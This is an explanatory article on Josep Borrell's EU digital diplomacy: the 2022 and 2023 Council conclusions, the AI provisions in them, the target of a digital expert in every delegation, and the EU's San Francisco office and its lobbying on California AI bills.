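# Josep Borrell and EU digital diplomacy: the Council conclusions of 2022 and 2023 and the San Francisco office

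## Why did Josep Borrell treat technology as a matter of foreign policy?

Josep Borrell, a Spanish politician, was the European Union's foreign policy chief from December 2019 to November 2024. During his term, the EU tried to make digital technology, and later artificial intelligence, a regular subject of its foreign policy. It called this digital diplomacy, which here means foreign policy about technology and its rules, not diplomats' use of social media. The member states' foreign ministers agreed texts on it in July 2022 and June 2023, and in September 2022 the EU opened an office in San Francisco to deal with the technology industry. Digital Watch's *EU Council Conclusions on digital diplomacy* (2022) noted that the EU's diplomats had until then worked mostly on cybersecurity. That older field, cyber diplomacy, covers cyberattacks and how states should behave in cyberspace.

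Borrell knew something of the industry from the early 1990s, when he led the liberalisation of Spain's telecoms as minister of public works and transport. He later served as president of the European Parliament and as Spain's foreign minister.

### What the post allows

Borrell was the EU's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy. The High Representative chairs the Foreign Affairs Council, where the foreign ministers of the 27 member states usually meet at least once a month, and is a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The High Representative also heads the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. According to the Council of the EU's *EU High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy*, the EEAS has 144 delegations abroad, the EU's equivalent of embassies. Kaja Kallas has held the post since December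 2024.

This post looks ideal for linking technology to diplomacy because it spans both, but its powers are modest. Under Article 24 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, governments decide foreign policy unanimously, with some exceptions, and cannot pass legislation in that field. On a subject like technology, foreign ministers can instead agree on Council conclusions, which set a political line. Conclusions are not binding, but ministers may use them to invite the Commission to propose a law, as the Council of the EU's *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council* explains.

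The Commission drafts EU digital law, and national ministers and the European Parliament adopt it. The Commission also enforces the rules that matter most to the largest technology companies: the Digital Services Act, which covers the duties of online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of the biggest ones. Under Article 18 of the Treaty on European Union, the High Representative is responsible within the Commission for external relations and for coordinating external action. Before the 2022 Council conclusions, *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU*, published by the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, observed that the commissioners for competition and the single market ran most digital policy, and that this sometimes made the EU's responses slow or divergent. The institute wanted a special representative for global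 digital affairs inside the EEAS.

Member states also keep their own diplomats. The Lisbon Treaty gave the High Representative's post its present form, but when governments signed it in 2007, they attached a statement that it did not affect their foreign policies or their representation abroad (EUR-Lex, *Declaration concerning the common foreign and security policy*, 2008). Denmark appointed a technology ambassador in 2017, with offices in Copenhagen, Beijing and Silicon Valley, five years before the EU opened its office in California.

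Borrell could put technology on the agenda of EU foreign ministers, propose a common line and use the EU's delegations abroad to argue for it. But he could not write or enforce technology rules, or tell national ambassadors to promote them, so he had to rely mostly on persuasion.

### From the Global Tech Panel to a ministers' debate

Borrell's predecessor, Federica Mogherini, had begun by consulting technology companies. In 2018 she created the Global Tech Panel, an informal group of people from the technology industry, investment and civil society. After its first meeting that June, she said diplomats and technology leaders needed a new conversation about solving problems together, according to the EEAS's *Global Tech Panel*. Members included Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Nicklas Lundblad, a Google vice-president. EUobserver reported that nobody outside the panel knew what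 advice they gave her. In EUobserver's *Mogherini's tech experts talk more freely in secret*, one participant defended meeting in private, saying that otherwise everyone would just give the corporate view.

In September 2018 the Global Tech Panel agreed on a pilot project in Tunisia to bring together technology leaders, educators and governments (EEAS, 2018). Its members later discussed AI with EU defence ministers, including how humans could keep control of autonomous weapons, according to the EEAS's *EU defence ministers discuss AI with Global Tech Panel experts*.

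In EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the EU's Cyber Diplomacy*, an interviewer who met Borrell in 2020 credited the Global Tech Panel with starting a conversation and raising awareness but judged that it had produced "few concrete outcomes". This was one observer's opinion, given without a list of the panel's results, and Borrell did not share it. He kept the panel going, but he first convened it on 18 February 2021, more than a year into his term, to discuss the recovery from the pandemic, education, health and digital projects in Africa, according to Agence Europe's *Mr Borrell convenes Global Tech Panel for first time* (2021).

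In his 2020 interview with EU Cyber Direct, Borrell emphasised the role of states. He said that companies had duties in cyberspace, but that governments could not delegate their special responsibility for international security to private partners. Asked how the EU could defend international institutions that China and Russia were bending to their own ends, he repeated a favourite phrase, that Europe must "speak the language of power". He meant more than military force. Other countries were turning trade and information into weapons, he said, and the EU had to strengthen its capacities until it could act on its own.

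He called this strategic autonomy and defined it as working with others whenever possible while being ready to act alone when necessary. For technology, that meant preventing outsiders from gaining excessive control of key sectors, protecting critical infrastructure, and keeping a say in international digital standards. Borrell had set out a related idea that August in the EEAS article *The Sinatra Doctrine* (2020), whose title alludes to the song "My Way". He argued that the EU should deal with the United States and China on its own terms to avoid being caught between them.

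When the interviewer asked what a European way would look like in cyberspace, Borrell spoke in rather general terms of an open, stable and secure cyberspace, respect for international law and protection of fundamental rights. Most of this was the established language of cyber diplomacy. He was more specific about data. He said Europe already handled it under strict standards of privacy and safety, and that the EU could lead by example if those standards proved effective and credible. This was the beginning of an argument about regulation as a source of influence.

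Ministers took up that argument in November 2020. In the Council of the EU's five-paragraph *Council Conclusions on Digital Diplomacy* (2020), they promised to use the EU's "regulatory powers", along with its other policies and instruments, to help shape global rules. They also welcomed an informal Digital Diplomacy Network of national foreign ministries, which had first met that May under the EEAS, and promised to return to the geopolitics of cyber and emerging technologies.

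On 12 July 2021, EU foreign ministers held what the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 12 July 2021* (2021) describes as a "first discussion" of the external and geopolitical impact of new digital technologies. Borrell told the press afterwards that foreign actors were using these technologies to manipulate information and interfere in democratic processes. He said the EU should respond with its "unique capacity as regulatory power", in remarks reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2021). He also announced a new EEAS division for connectivity and digital transformation, a small step that he had the power to take himself.

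The Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Affairs Council meeting in Brussels* (2021) reported broad support for an ambitious digital foreign policy. Some governments had more defensive concerns. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg jointly stressed the need to defend the EU's digital sovereignty, according to Chronicle.lu. Latvia's minister wanted more digital sovereignty to reduce dependence on outside countries, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ārlietu ministrs* (2021). Borrell's later argument had to accommodate two different aims, writing global rules and depending less on foreign suppliers.

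### Control, rules and power

Ministers approved the first full text on digital diplomacy on 18 July 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Borrell said that day that digital issues had become "a battleground of technologies, values and narrative" and were no longer a subject for engineers, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council agrees on more concerted European approach to challenges*. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 18 July 2022* (2022) summarised his point as being that the EU was equipping itself with another foreign policy tool for the "global technological power game".

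Technology was a lower priority than this suggests. On his way into the same meeting, Borrell gave digital diplomacy half a sentence and added that the important thing was still Ukraine, according to the transcript in the EEAS's *Foreign Affairs Council* (2022). On 26 June 2023, he told reporters that control over technology was fast becoming "the most important arena of geopolitical competition". In the transcript, the EEAS's *Foreign Affairs Council* (2023), the journalists then asked about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kosovo, but not about technology.

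Borrell made the case at length days after that meeting, in an EEAS blog post titled *Our stakes in digital diplomacy*. He started from the belief that whether rules or raw power govern the world matters more than how many great powers there are. He thought this was nowhere truer than in the digital world.

Borrell first addressed control of the internet. He credited its success to the multi-stakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society run it together. Some states wanted to decide alone how it is run. As evidence, he cited a joint declaration that Russia and China issued shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, in which they asserted a sovereign right to regulate "national segments of the Internet". Borrell held that this idea leads directly to the internet becoming a tool for controlling populations. He feared a "splinternet", divided between an open network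 and a state-controlled one.

Borrell did not address a difficulty in his contrast between rules and power. The EU also claims the right to regulate what happens online within its territory, and does so more thoroughly than most. This is compatible with objecting to government control over the network and what people may say on it, if one distinguishes such control from laws on how companies treat their users, made by elected legislatures and open to challenge in court. Borrell's contrast depends on that distinction, and a sceptical government in Africa or Asia might well ask him to explain it.

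Borrell next argued that the online world needs rules that everyone accepts, and he used AI as his example. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had brought AI to public attention and had enormous potential to boost innovation. He added that "well-founded" concerns about data and privacy had led some governments and businesses to ban their staff from using the models. Some "authoritative voices from inside the tech industry", he wrote, were even warning of possible "existential risks" and saying that AI could cause people to be "harmed or killed". His own conclusion was that AI obviously has "enormous strategic and security implications".

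Borrell took this warning seriously enough to call its authors authoritative, but he did not say that he shared it, how such harm might come about, or what foreign ministers should do to prevent it. He described only the privacy concerns as "well-founded". He then turned to regulation. Critics, he wrote, had once dismissed any EU thinking about AI rules as the work of bureaucrats intent on killing innovation, but now many people, "also in Silicon Valley", were awaiting the AI Act, though they did not necessarily welcome it. The act, which sets duties according to risk, was then still under negotiation. In this post, Borrell used the danger of AI mainly to argue that the EU had been right to start regulating early.

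Finally, Borrell wrote that Europe must also be a technology leader to set rules, and he had told the press much the same on 26 June. In July 2021 he had presented regulatory capacity as the EU's special asset without attaching that condition. He had talked about protecting key technological sectors in 2020, but now he made Europe's standing as a rule-setter depend on its technological strength.

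### The objection from industrial weakness

Borrell raised the objection himself, writing that it was fashionable to call EU rules "doomed" because Europe lacks the industrial firepower of China or the United States.

The Elcano Royal Institute put the EU's share of world production of advanced data-processing components, especially microprocessors, at only about 10%. It also quoted Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2020 that Europe had been "too slow" and now depended on others. China had invested more than $17 billion since 2013 in fibre-optic cables, data centres and e-commerce abroad. *The geopolitics of technology*, a brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, described China as selling attractively priced 5G technology to gain control of telecom networks, and as making countries technologically dependent to weaken their political sovereignty.

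The "Brussels effect", through which EU rules often spread abroad, partly answers the objection. Companies that want to sell in the EU adopt its rules, and some then apply them elsewhere because one standard is cheaper than several. This depends on Europe's customers, so a foreign company has to comply whether or not it has a European rival. The objection is stronger where the EU market gives no leverage, for instance when an African government is choosing who will build its network and on what terms. Borrell seems to have accepted this, because he replied that the EU was learning not to "simply rely on regulation".

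Borrell's most striking evidence was that two of the world's top five supercomputers, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Bologna, were European. Both came out of EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, its member states and private companies. The claim was correct in June 2023, when Lumi ranked third and Leonardo fourth in the TOP500, the standard ranking, which is published twice a year. It no longer held by November 2025, when they had fallen to ninth and tenth, though Jupiter, a newer EuroHPC machine in Germany, ranked fourth.

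Even in 2023, the supercomputers Lumi and Leonardo supported Borrell's case less than he wanted. Lumi runs on processors from AMD, and Leonardo on processors from Intel and Nvidia. All three companies are American, and this dependence worried the Elcano Royal Institute. He recommended the machines for public research on climate change and pandemics, which gives Europe no obvious power over the technology market. AI was his main example of a technology that needed rules, but he named no European AI model or AI company. The companies he did name were ASML (chip-manufacturing machines), Schneider (electrical equipment) and SAP (business software), which he mentioned as the "rare crown jewels" people usually cite.

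Borrell's case was stronger on network equipment. European companies made a significant part of what he called the plumbing of the digital world, from undersea cables to 5G mobile equipment, and sold it in markets "from Jordan to Costa Rica". He gave no market shares, but the evidence is directly relevant to the problem because a government that distrusts Chinese equipment needs another supplier, and Ericsson and Nokia are among the few companies that can supply a mobile network.

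The rest of the EU's response was investment. Borrell had argued since 2022 that the EU was in a "battle of offers" as well as a battle of narratives, meaning that partner countries compare what each power will build for them. The EU's offer was Global Gateway, its programme for investing in infrastructure abroad. Its first projects in Africa and Latin America included fibre-optic cables and data centres. To show the need for investment, Borrell said in the June press conference that less than half the population of Latin America and the Caribbean had access to broadband. He promised African governments a "fair model" in which their data would support local businesses and Europe would not simply take it for its own profit.

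This is a sensible answer to the objection, but in 2023 it was mostly a statement of intent. The post lists types of project without sums or completion dates, so a reader cannot compare the European offer with the Chinese one. Borrell also could not make the offer alone, because it relied on money and companies that the High Representative does not control.

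## What did the 2022 and 2023 Council conclusions ask the EU to do?

Borrell needed the member states' written commitment to digital diplomacy, and they gave it twice. On 18 July 2022, foreign ministers approved the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2022), which has 30 paragraphs. On 26 June 2023, they added the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2023), which has 16 mostly longer paragraphs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Lessons from last mandate over the 2019-2024 period* describes the 2022 agreement as the first coordinated support for digital diplomacy from all 27 governments, which is slightly generous because ministers had agreed a much shorter text in 2020. That earlier text did not set out in any detail what the policy was for.

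### Fifteen purposes

In paragraph 6 of the 2022 conclusions, ministers listed fifteen purposes of digital diplomacy. They wanted the EU to defend human rights online, keep the internet open under the multi-stakeholder model and influence international technology standards. They also wanted it to promote its digital laws abroad, support the "global reach" of European businesses, back trusted infrastructure through Global Gateway, and find out where Europe and its partners depended too heavily on others for important technologies.

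Ministers did not rank these purposes, perhaps because 27 governments found it easier to add purposes than to choose between them. The purposes can conflict. For example, a diplomat who complains to a government about its internet shutdowns may find it harder to interest that government in European network equipment.

Ministers also tied the new policy to older ones, asking for the EU's work on digital technology, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats" (hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation campaigns) to be "fully coherent". They promised to keep using the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, the set of measures, including sanctions, with which the EU responds to cyberattacks. They asked the High Representative, the Commission and the member states to act against disinformation while keeping the internet open and respecting freedom of expression, but did not explain how to balance the two. They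 were more practical about elections, and wanted every EU election observation mission to routinely follow the online campaign.

The 2022 conclusions do not mention Russia, even though ministers approved them five months after the invasion of Ukraine. The 2023 conclusions opened with Russia's war, named Russia as a source of disinformation and added a paragraph on Ukraine's digital networks. Neither set named China, although Chinese competition was a large part of the case for having the policy. The closest reference was a call in 2023 to promote "trusted vendors", which in EU usage generally means alternatives to Chinese equipment makers.

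### Priority actions

In 2023, ministers moved from stating purposes to listing "priority actions". These fill fourteen paragraphs and range from 6G standards to the safety of journalists, which is broad for a list of priorities. But ministers were more specific than before about the people and meetings that digital diplomacy would need.

| Subject | July 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Diplomacy Network | Strengthen it as a place for member states to coordinate and share information | Hold strategic discussions and meet regularly with other European and like-minded partners |
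| Hubs | Strengthen regional hubs in key EU Delegations | Promote informal hubs where EU Delegations and national embassies work together |
| Training | Develop training for EU and national diplomats | Train diplomats before they take up posts in EU Delegations |
| Expertise | Improve the EU's analysis of technology and digital policy | Have at least one official with relevant expertise in every EU Delegation within two years |
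| Industry | Continue dialogue on the misuse of technology and make use of a global tech panel | Explore "structured cooperation" on critical technologies and secure connectivity |
| Next debate | By summer 2023 | By summer 2024 |

Ministers addressed most of these requests to the High Representative and the Commission together, often adding the member states. Across both years, the only task they gave Borrell alone was to develop the training, in 2022. Sharing the tasks reflects how the EU divides its powers, but it also makes it hard to say who is at fault when no one acts on a request.

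The Digital Diplomacy Network has at least once done what ministers asked. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Revised draft progress report on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2024), an entry in a public register of EU documents, the network met twice in April 2024 before holding an "extended" meeting on the 25th. One of the earlier meetings dealt only with the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement then under negotiation.

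The meaning of "hub" changed between the two texts. In 2022, ministers used "regional hub" to mean an EU Delegation with a wider role in digital matters. The informal hub of 2023 is a much cheaper arrangement in which diplomats already posted to the same country, at the EU Delegation and the national embassies, share information and act together. By June 2026, informal hubs existed in Brazil, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, according to a Commission stocktaking published as the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). The Commission said that the hubs helped to coordinate the promotion of European technology companies, and that it might extend them to other countries. Ministers had not said how many hubs they wanted.

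Ministers' approach to companies changed more. In 2022, they wanted to talk to online platforms, other businesses and civil society about "challenges and misuse". In 2023, they wanted to find common ground with the technology industry that would "benefit both the EU and the industry", and they hoped companies would help to spread European standards. They proposed to work through existing bodies, including the business group that advises on Global Gateway, and to draw on the experience of the San Francisco office. They no longer mentioned a global tech panel. This was still only an invitation to "explore avenues" for cooperation, with no date, budget or list of companies.

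In 2022, ministers supported "digital economy packages", which combine investment in a partner country's networks with training and help in writing digital rules. In summer 2023, they welcomed the announcement of packages for Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Colombia.

### Artificial intelligence

The 2022 conclusions never use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Digital Watch noticed this at the time and described the text as neutral between technologies, since it singled out none apart from two paragraphs on data. The closest reference is to "emerging and foundational technologies". The omission is odd, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and ministers wanted diplomats to promote the EU's digital laws.

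Eleven months later, ministers named AI in five of their 16 paragraphs:

- In the introduction, AI is their example of a technology with a "transformative impact" whose development "has accelerated rapidly".
- It is also their example of a technology that needs a human-centric approach, meaning one that starts from human rights and the interests of individuals.
- They put it on a list of critical technologies, with semiconductors, 5G and quantum technologies, on which the EU should work with partner countries.
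- They noted a promise by the EU and the United States to cooperate more closely on it.
- They offered to help partner countries regulate it.

The most likely reason for the change is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Diplomacy with the United States also contributed. Ministers took the transatlantic promise from a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, where the two sides had cited the "rapid pace" of technological change.

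In the human-centric paragraph, which has the most substance, ministers wrote that protecting human rights requires "a risk-based approach", as in the AI Act. They also wanted "regular and comprehensive human rights impact assessments", which examine whose rights a system could harm and how to prevent it. This was to apply to the design, development and use of a technology.

Ministers had already asked in 2022 for a human rights approach to the "whole life-cycle" of digital technologies. In 2023 they added AI as the leading example, the reference to risk and the assessments. They were writing about digital technologies in general, so they asked for nothing that applied to AI alone. They wrote that the assessments "are needed" without saying whether companies or governments should carry them out, or who would check the results. An EU diplomat could use the principle in a negotiation but would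 have to look to the AI Act, then unfinished, for the details.

According to the summary of the debate in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 26 June 2023* (2023), ministers agreed that the EU should help to write the "global digital rulebook", from data protection to AI, and also be a leading technological power. They treated AI as a question of rights, economic competition and partnerships. They did not mention the industry's warnings about AI that Borrell quoted in his blog post days later, or discuss how governments should cooperate if an AI system became dangerous.

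In January 2024, eleven member states, including Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands, signed a paper on "ensuring a strategic and coordinated EU approach" to the global governance of AI, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Digital Diplomacy* (2024). The title suggests that these governments thought the 2023 conclusions had not settled how the EU would act on AI abroad.

### An expert in every delegation

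Most of what ministers asked for in the two texts can't be checked, because nobody can establish whether the EU has "strengthened" its role or "promoted" its values enough. The clearest exception is in paragraph 15 of the 2023 conclusions, where ministers invited the High Representative and the Commission to ensure "within two years" that every EU Delegation had at least one official with relevant expertise in digital diplomacy, which meant about 144 officials by 26 June 2025.

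EU delegations needed more help with digital diplomacy. The European Council on Foreign Relations interviewed heads of delegations for a May 2022 brief and concluded that delegations already practised digital diplomacy, but often "reactively and inadequately", because they lacked expertise, money and support from Brussels. The Danish and Spanish foreign ministries supported the brief, and Denmark was then pressing for an EU digital diplomacy strategy, so the study was not fully independent of the campaign for one. Still, the heads of delegations had little obvious reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings, except perhaps to get more staff.

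ECFR also doubted that training would be enough. It expected trained diplomats to serve as the EU's "eyes, ears, and initiators", able to spot a new law or a possible partnership but not to negotiate highly technical questions. It wanted digital specialists in regional hubs to help several delegations with those questions. Some larger delegations and regional hubs already had specialists in trade, health or the environment, but very few had any in digital policy. ECFR also wanted the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, to help on request.

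The 2023 target went further than ECFR's proposal by covering every delegation, but it did not provide the regional specialists. One official in a small delegation, probably with several other subjects to follow, can report on a debate about AI regulation but would find it harder to advise a foreign ministry on the details.

No public record shows that the EU met the target. The EEAS's *Digital Diplomacy for a secure and competitive Europe* (2025) is dated 25 June 2025, one day before the deadline, and the EEAS has since updated it with events up to June 2026. It covers the 2023 priority actions but doesn't mention the target. The Commission's June 2026 stocktaking includes partnerships, cables, business events and the five informal hubs, but no figures on expertise in delegations.

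There are some hints that the work was unfinished. In May 2025, a month before the deadline, *International Digital Strategy* (2025), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called it "crucial" to equip EU delegations with cyber and technology specialists. However, the association's members would benefit from diplomats who know their products, and it may have wanted more than the one official that ministers had requested. There is also little evidence of training. The European Security and Defence College's *Cyber Diplomacy Advanced Training* (2025) describes a three-day course in Rome that June with 12 participants, but the course was on cyber diplomacy rather than digital diplomacy.

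The EU may have met the target without announcing it. Ministers did not define "relevant expertise", which makes the target easier to meet and harder to verify. A delegation could perhaps count an official who had taken a short course.

The Council has a way to follow up such requests. The Council of the EU's *Stocktaking exercise on the implementation of recent Council conclusions on cyber issues* (2025), a table circulated by the Council presidency in February 2025, broke six sets of conclusions into individual measures and listed the body responsible, the deadline and the status of each. It included conclusions from as far back as 2020 but not those on digital diplomacy, which is unsurprising for an exercise about cybersecurity. A similar table for digital diplomacy would have shown whether each delegation had its official.

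### The promised debate of 2024

Ministers returned to digital diplomacy in 2024, roughly on time. On 22 July, they exchanged views on it under "Current affairs", after discussing a progress report by the EEAS and the Commission, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 22 July 2024* (2024). The summary covers the subject in one sentence. The year before, digital diplomacy had been a separate item and ministers had approved new conclusions on it, but this time they approved none. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza took up much of the meeting.

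The EEAS gives a more favourable account, in which ministers assessed four years of progress and stressed the importance of new technologies for foreign policy. The progress report might show how many delegations had their expert halfway to the deadline, but there seems to be no public version of the final report, and the drafts in the Austrian Parliament's register are marked LIMITE, which restricts their circulation. Ministers had asked for regular reporting to the Council, so their terms did not require publication.

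### Who runs the policy?

Digital Watch mainly criticized the 2022 conclusions for leaving a "confusing situation" over who manages digital diplomacy. Ministers relied on two networks, the Digital Diplomacy Network and a separate one for cyber ambassadors, who deal mainly with security. Digital Watch wanted a single structure and pointed to the United States, which had combined digital and cyber diplomacy.

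Ministers did not adopt this suggestion in 2023. They kept both networks and asked them to coordinate more closely, as they had in 2022. The subject went to the Council's working party on cyber issues, where national officials prepare ministers' decisions. When that group discussed the draft progress report in May 2024, it invited members of the telecommunications working party to take part, according to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2024). The policy now had a regular committee, but that committee dealt mainly with cybersecurity, which the 2022 conclusions were supposed to move beyond.

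The 2023 conclusions did better on Digital Watch's other criticisms. Besides naming AI, they covered digital trade much more fully and supported the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on how to run the internet. Digital Watch had called the forum's absence from the 2022 text "most surprising".

ECDPM, a think tank that works on Europe's relations with Africa, was more concerned about the gap between the EU's domestic laws and its foreign policy. Its *Digital diplomacy and the EU’s quest for digital geopolitical relevance* argues that EU lawmakers too often treated the effects on other countries as an afterthought, including in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. ECDPM wanted officials who deal with foreign countries to have a say while the EU was drafting a law, and it wanted studies of the law's likely effects abroad. It also called for more digital specialists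 in foreign ministries and more people with foreign policy expertise in digital ministries and the Commission's domestic departments.

Ministers acted on only part of this. They set a target for delegations that would have brought more digital knowledge into diplomacy, but no equivalent target for bringing diplomats' knowledge into lawmaking. In 2022 they had said that reports on digital policy abroad should inform EU legislation, and in 2023 they again called for coherence between internal and external policies, but they did not ask for studies of how EU laws affect other countries. This omission matters for the Brussels effect, because a government in Africa or Latin America may have to deal with the effects of an EU law that nobody consulted it about.

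ECFR's largest proposal was for a joint task force of the EEAS and the Commission to draft a full digital diplomacy strategy. Ministers commissioned no such strategy in 2022 or 2023. ECDPM thought a strategy might help, but that it mattered more for the Commission's leaders to deliver the coherence they had already promised. The EU's heads of state and government eventually asked for a joint policy paper in April 2024, and the Commission and the High Representative adopted the International Digital Strategy in June 2025, three years after ECFR's brief. That month, another think tank, CEPS (2025), credited the EU with building the Digital Diplomacy Network and coordinating better with its delegations, but judged that its international work on digital policy had "so far lacked a coordinated vision".

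## What does the EU office in San Francisco do, and what has it achieved?

The EU opened an office in San Francisco, inside the Irish consulate, six weeks after ministers approved the 2022 conclusions. The idea went back to the 2021 EU-US summit, where the two sides promised closer cooperation on technology. Ministers included the office in paragraph 24 of the conclusions. According to EEAS's *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), the office works under the EU Delegation in Washington and alongside the member states' consulates in the area.

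In that announcement, Borrell called the office a "concrete step" in the EU's work on cyber issues, hybrid threats and foreign manipulation of information. He didn't mention AI. But after visiting California in May 2024, he wrote in the EEAS's *Three lessons from California* that awareness of the dangers of AI had prompted the EU to set up the office. This looks like hindsight, since ChatGPT came out three months after the office opened.

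The office's first head was Gerard de Graaf, a Dutch official who had spent more than 30 years at the European Commission and had just directed its work on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The EU had given up an earlier presence in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. De Graaf said in Newsio's *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago* (2023) that somebody of "infinite wisdom" had decided to step back just as the internet boom began.

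De Graaf started with a team of two, which had grown to four by late September 2022 and five by March 2023. He expected it to stay small. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, formally inaugurated the office on 22 June 2023. De Graaf had described sharing space with the Irish as temporary, but in May 2026 the office was still on the same floor of the same building. In late November 2026 the EEAS still listed him as head, with Joanna Smolinska, who arrived with him in 2022, as deputy. The EU does not appear to have published a budget for the office or a current staff total.

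### Explaining the rules without enforcing them

The office explains EU law to Americans and reports to Brussels on new technology and American policy. De Graaf thought this required people in San Francisco. In EU Cyber Direct's *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, he said that Californians look towards the Pacific and don't think much about the EU. If nobody explained its policies, they would fill the gap with "caricatures, myths and misunderstandings", such as the belief that Europe regulates technology because it can't compete in it.

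He meets the large companies one at a time because they don't like to talk in front of competitors. He said the EU could gather them in one room in Brussels, but not in San Francisco. The companies shared some worries about the two new laws, yet each wanted the laws fully applied to its rivals. Meeting them separately probably makes them more candid than they were in the Global Tech Panel's group discussions, but it leaves outsiders with almost no record of what the talks achieve.

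One advantage of being in San Francisco was access to people who could change products. In MLex's *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech* (2022), de Graaf said companies would have to redesign software to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Apple, for instance, would have to open up its app store while keeping it secure. He said engineers needed to start about a year before the obligations took effect, and he wanted company leaders to hear this from him directly, not through their lawyers in Brussels.

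De Graaf has always said that he enforces nothing. "We are not here to write fines," he told MLex, and he later said that the office was not a "sheriff outpost". This is legally correct, because the Commission in Brussels handles enforcement. But reporting back can come close to supervision. In 2023, de Graaf asked a social media platform how it would watch for disinformation before Poland's October election, and learned that it had one person in the region. He told Newsio that the answer was "not entirely reassuring", but did not name the company. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act would want this kind of information.

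In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, told de Graaf that the EU seemed to have opened the office mainly as a "regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil". He noted that it opened between the Council's approval of the Digital Markets Act and its approval of the Digital Services Act, and that the EU had picked de Graaf, who helped design both laws, to run it. He also quoted de Graaf's statement that his role was to "facilitate the implementation and the compliance". Cruz gave de Graaf two weeks to list every meeting with American officials and companies.

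Cruz had a point about the timing, since the office existed in part to prepare American companies for the two laws. Christian Borggreen of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Google and Amazon, welcomed this in Feingold's *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'*, saying the office would help firms understand the coming rules. But helping a company comply is different from punishing it, and Cruz gave no example of the office punishing one.

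### Three American audiences

De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that Americans had no single view of the EU's platform laws. He said the largest companies understood the laws perfectly and were preparing to comply, whether they liked them or not, because they needed the European market. Academics, civil society groups and smaller businesses hurt by the largest companies' market power were often sympathetic, and some hoped Europe would solve problems that American politics could not. Politicians in Washington were the hardest to satisfy, since some accused the EU of targeting American companies. He answered that the rules applied to everyone operating in the EU, including European and Chinese firms.

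He said that even people in the sympathetic group, who shared the EU's analysis, might not choose its solutions, because American law tends to deal with particular problems one by one, while the EU prefers comprehensive systems. A well-attended talk at Stanford about the Digital Services Act may therefore improve the EU's reputation without bringing an American version of the law any closer.

The office also helped European start-ups find American investors. In *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (Wanat, 2023), de Graaf said that European companies still struggled to raise the $50 million to $100 million they needed to expand. His team had run a pilot programme for several start-ups backed by the European Innovation Council, an EU investment body, and all of them got funding. He gave no names or sums, and the start-ups had already passed one selection, so some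 might have found investors anyway. He acknowledged that the help could backfire if the best companies then moved to the United States, though he thought this less likely than it used to be.

### Influence in Sacramento

The best evidence that the office might have changed something comes from California's state legislature. De Graaf saw an opportunity there early on because Congress looked unlikely to regulate the technology industry and other states often copy California. Borrell adopted the idea and wrote in 2024 that Sacramento was where the "Brussels effect" met the "California effect".

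In February 2024 de Graaf testified on the AI Act before the privacy committee of the State Assembly, the legislature's lower house. By late May, EU officials had made at least six trips to Sacramento in two months, according to a CalMatters report republished by Piedmont Exedra. De Graaf discussed three bills in particular:

- AB 2930, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, against discrimination by automated systems that make decisions about people.
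- SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, which would have made developers of advanced AI models put safeguards in place against threats to public safety.
- AB 3211, by Buffy Wicks, which would have required online platforms to label AI-generated images and videos.

De Graaf estimated that together they would cover "70-80%" of the AI Act. He did not explain this figure, and it seems high. For example, Bauer-Kahan's bill did not include the AI Act's restrictions on police use of AI.

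None of the three became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and the other two did not pass the State Senate before the session ended. The German Marshall Fund, which had taken six members of the European Parliament to Sacramento that March, found that the office had been "instrumental" in arranging contacts with legislators but had less contact with the governor's side. That weakness turned out to matter, because Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on advanced models before Wiener's later bill on the subject, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California State Senate credits that group's work in its account of the bill's background, and there is no sign of a role for the EU office.

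The EU is more likely to have influenced AB 2885, a smaller bill that gave California law a common definition of artificial intelligence. Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024. De Graaf said his office had worked on the definition with Bauer-Kahan and Tom Umberg, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, because laws with different definitions are almost impossible to align. Umberg confirmed that his committee's lawyers had met with EU officials many times.

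The documents suggest a more indirect influence. In his slides for the Assembly committee, de Graaf (2024) set the AI Act's definition of AI beside that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to show how closely they matched. Seven weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024) explained that Bauer-Kahan had adapted the OECD's definition and taken one phrase from an American standards agency. The analysis does not mention the EU office. California and the EU have similar wording because both drew on the OECD. De Graaf may have encouraged legislators to use the OECD's definition, but they had a good reason to do so without him, since many of the 63 AI bills and resolutions before them defined the term differently.

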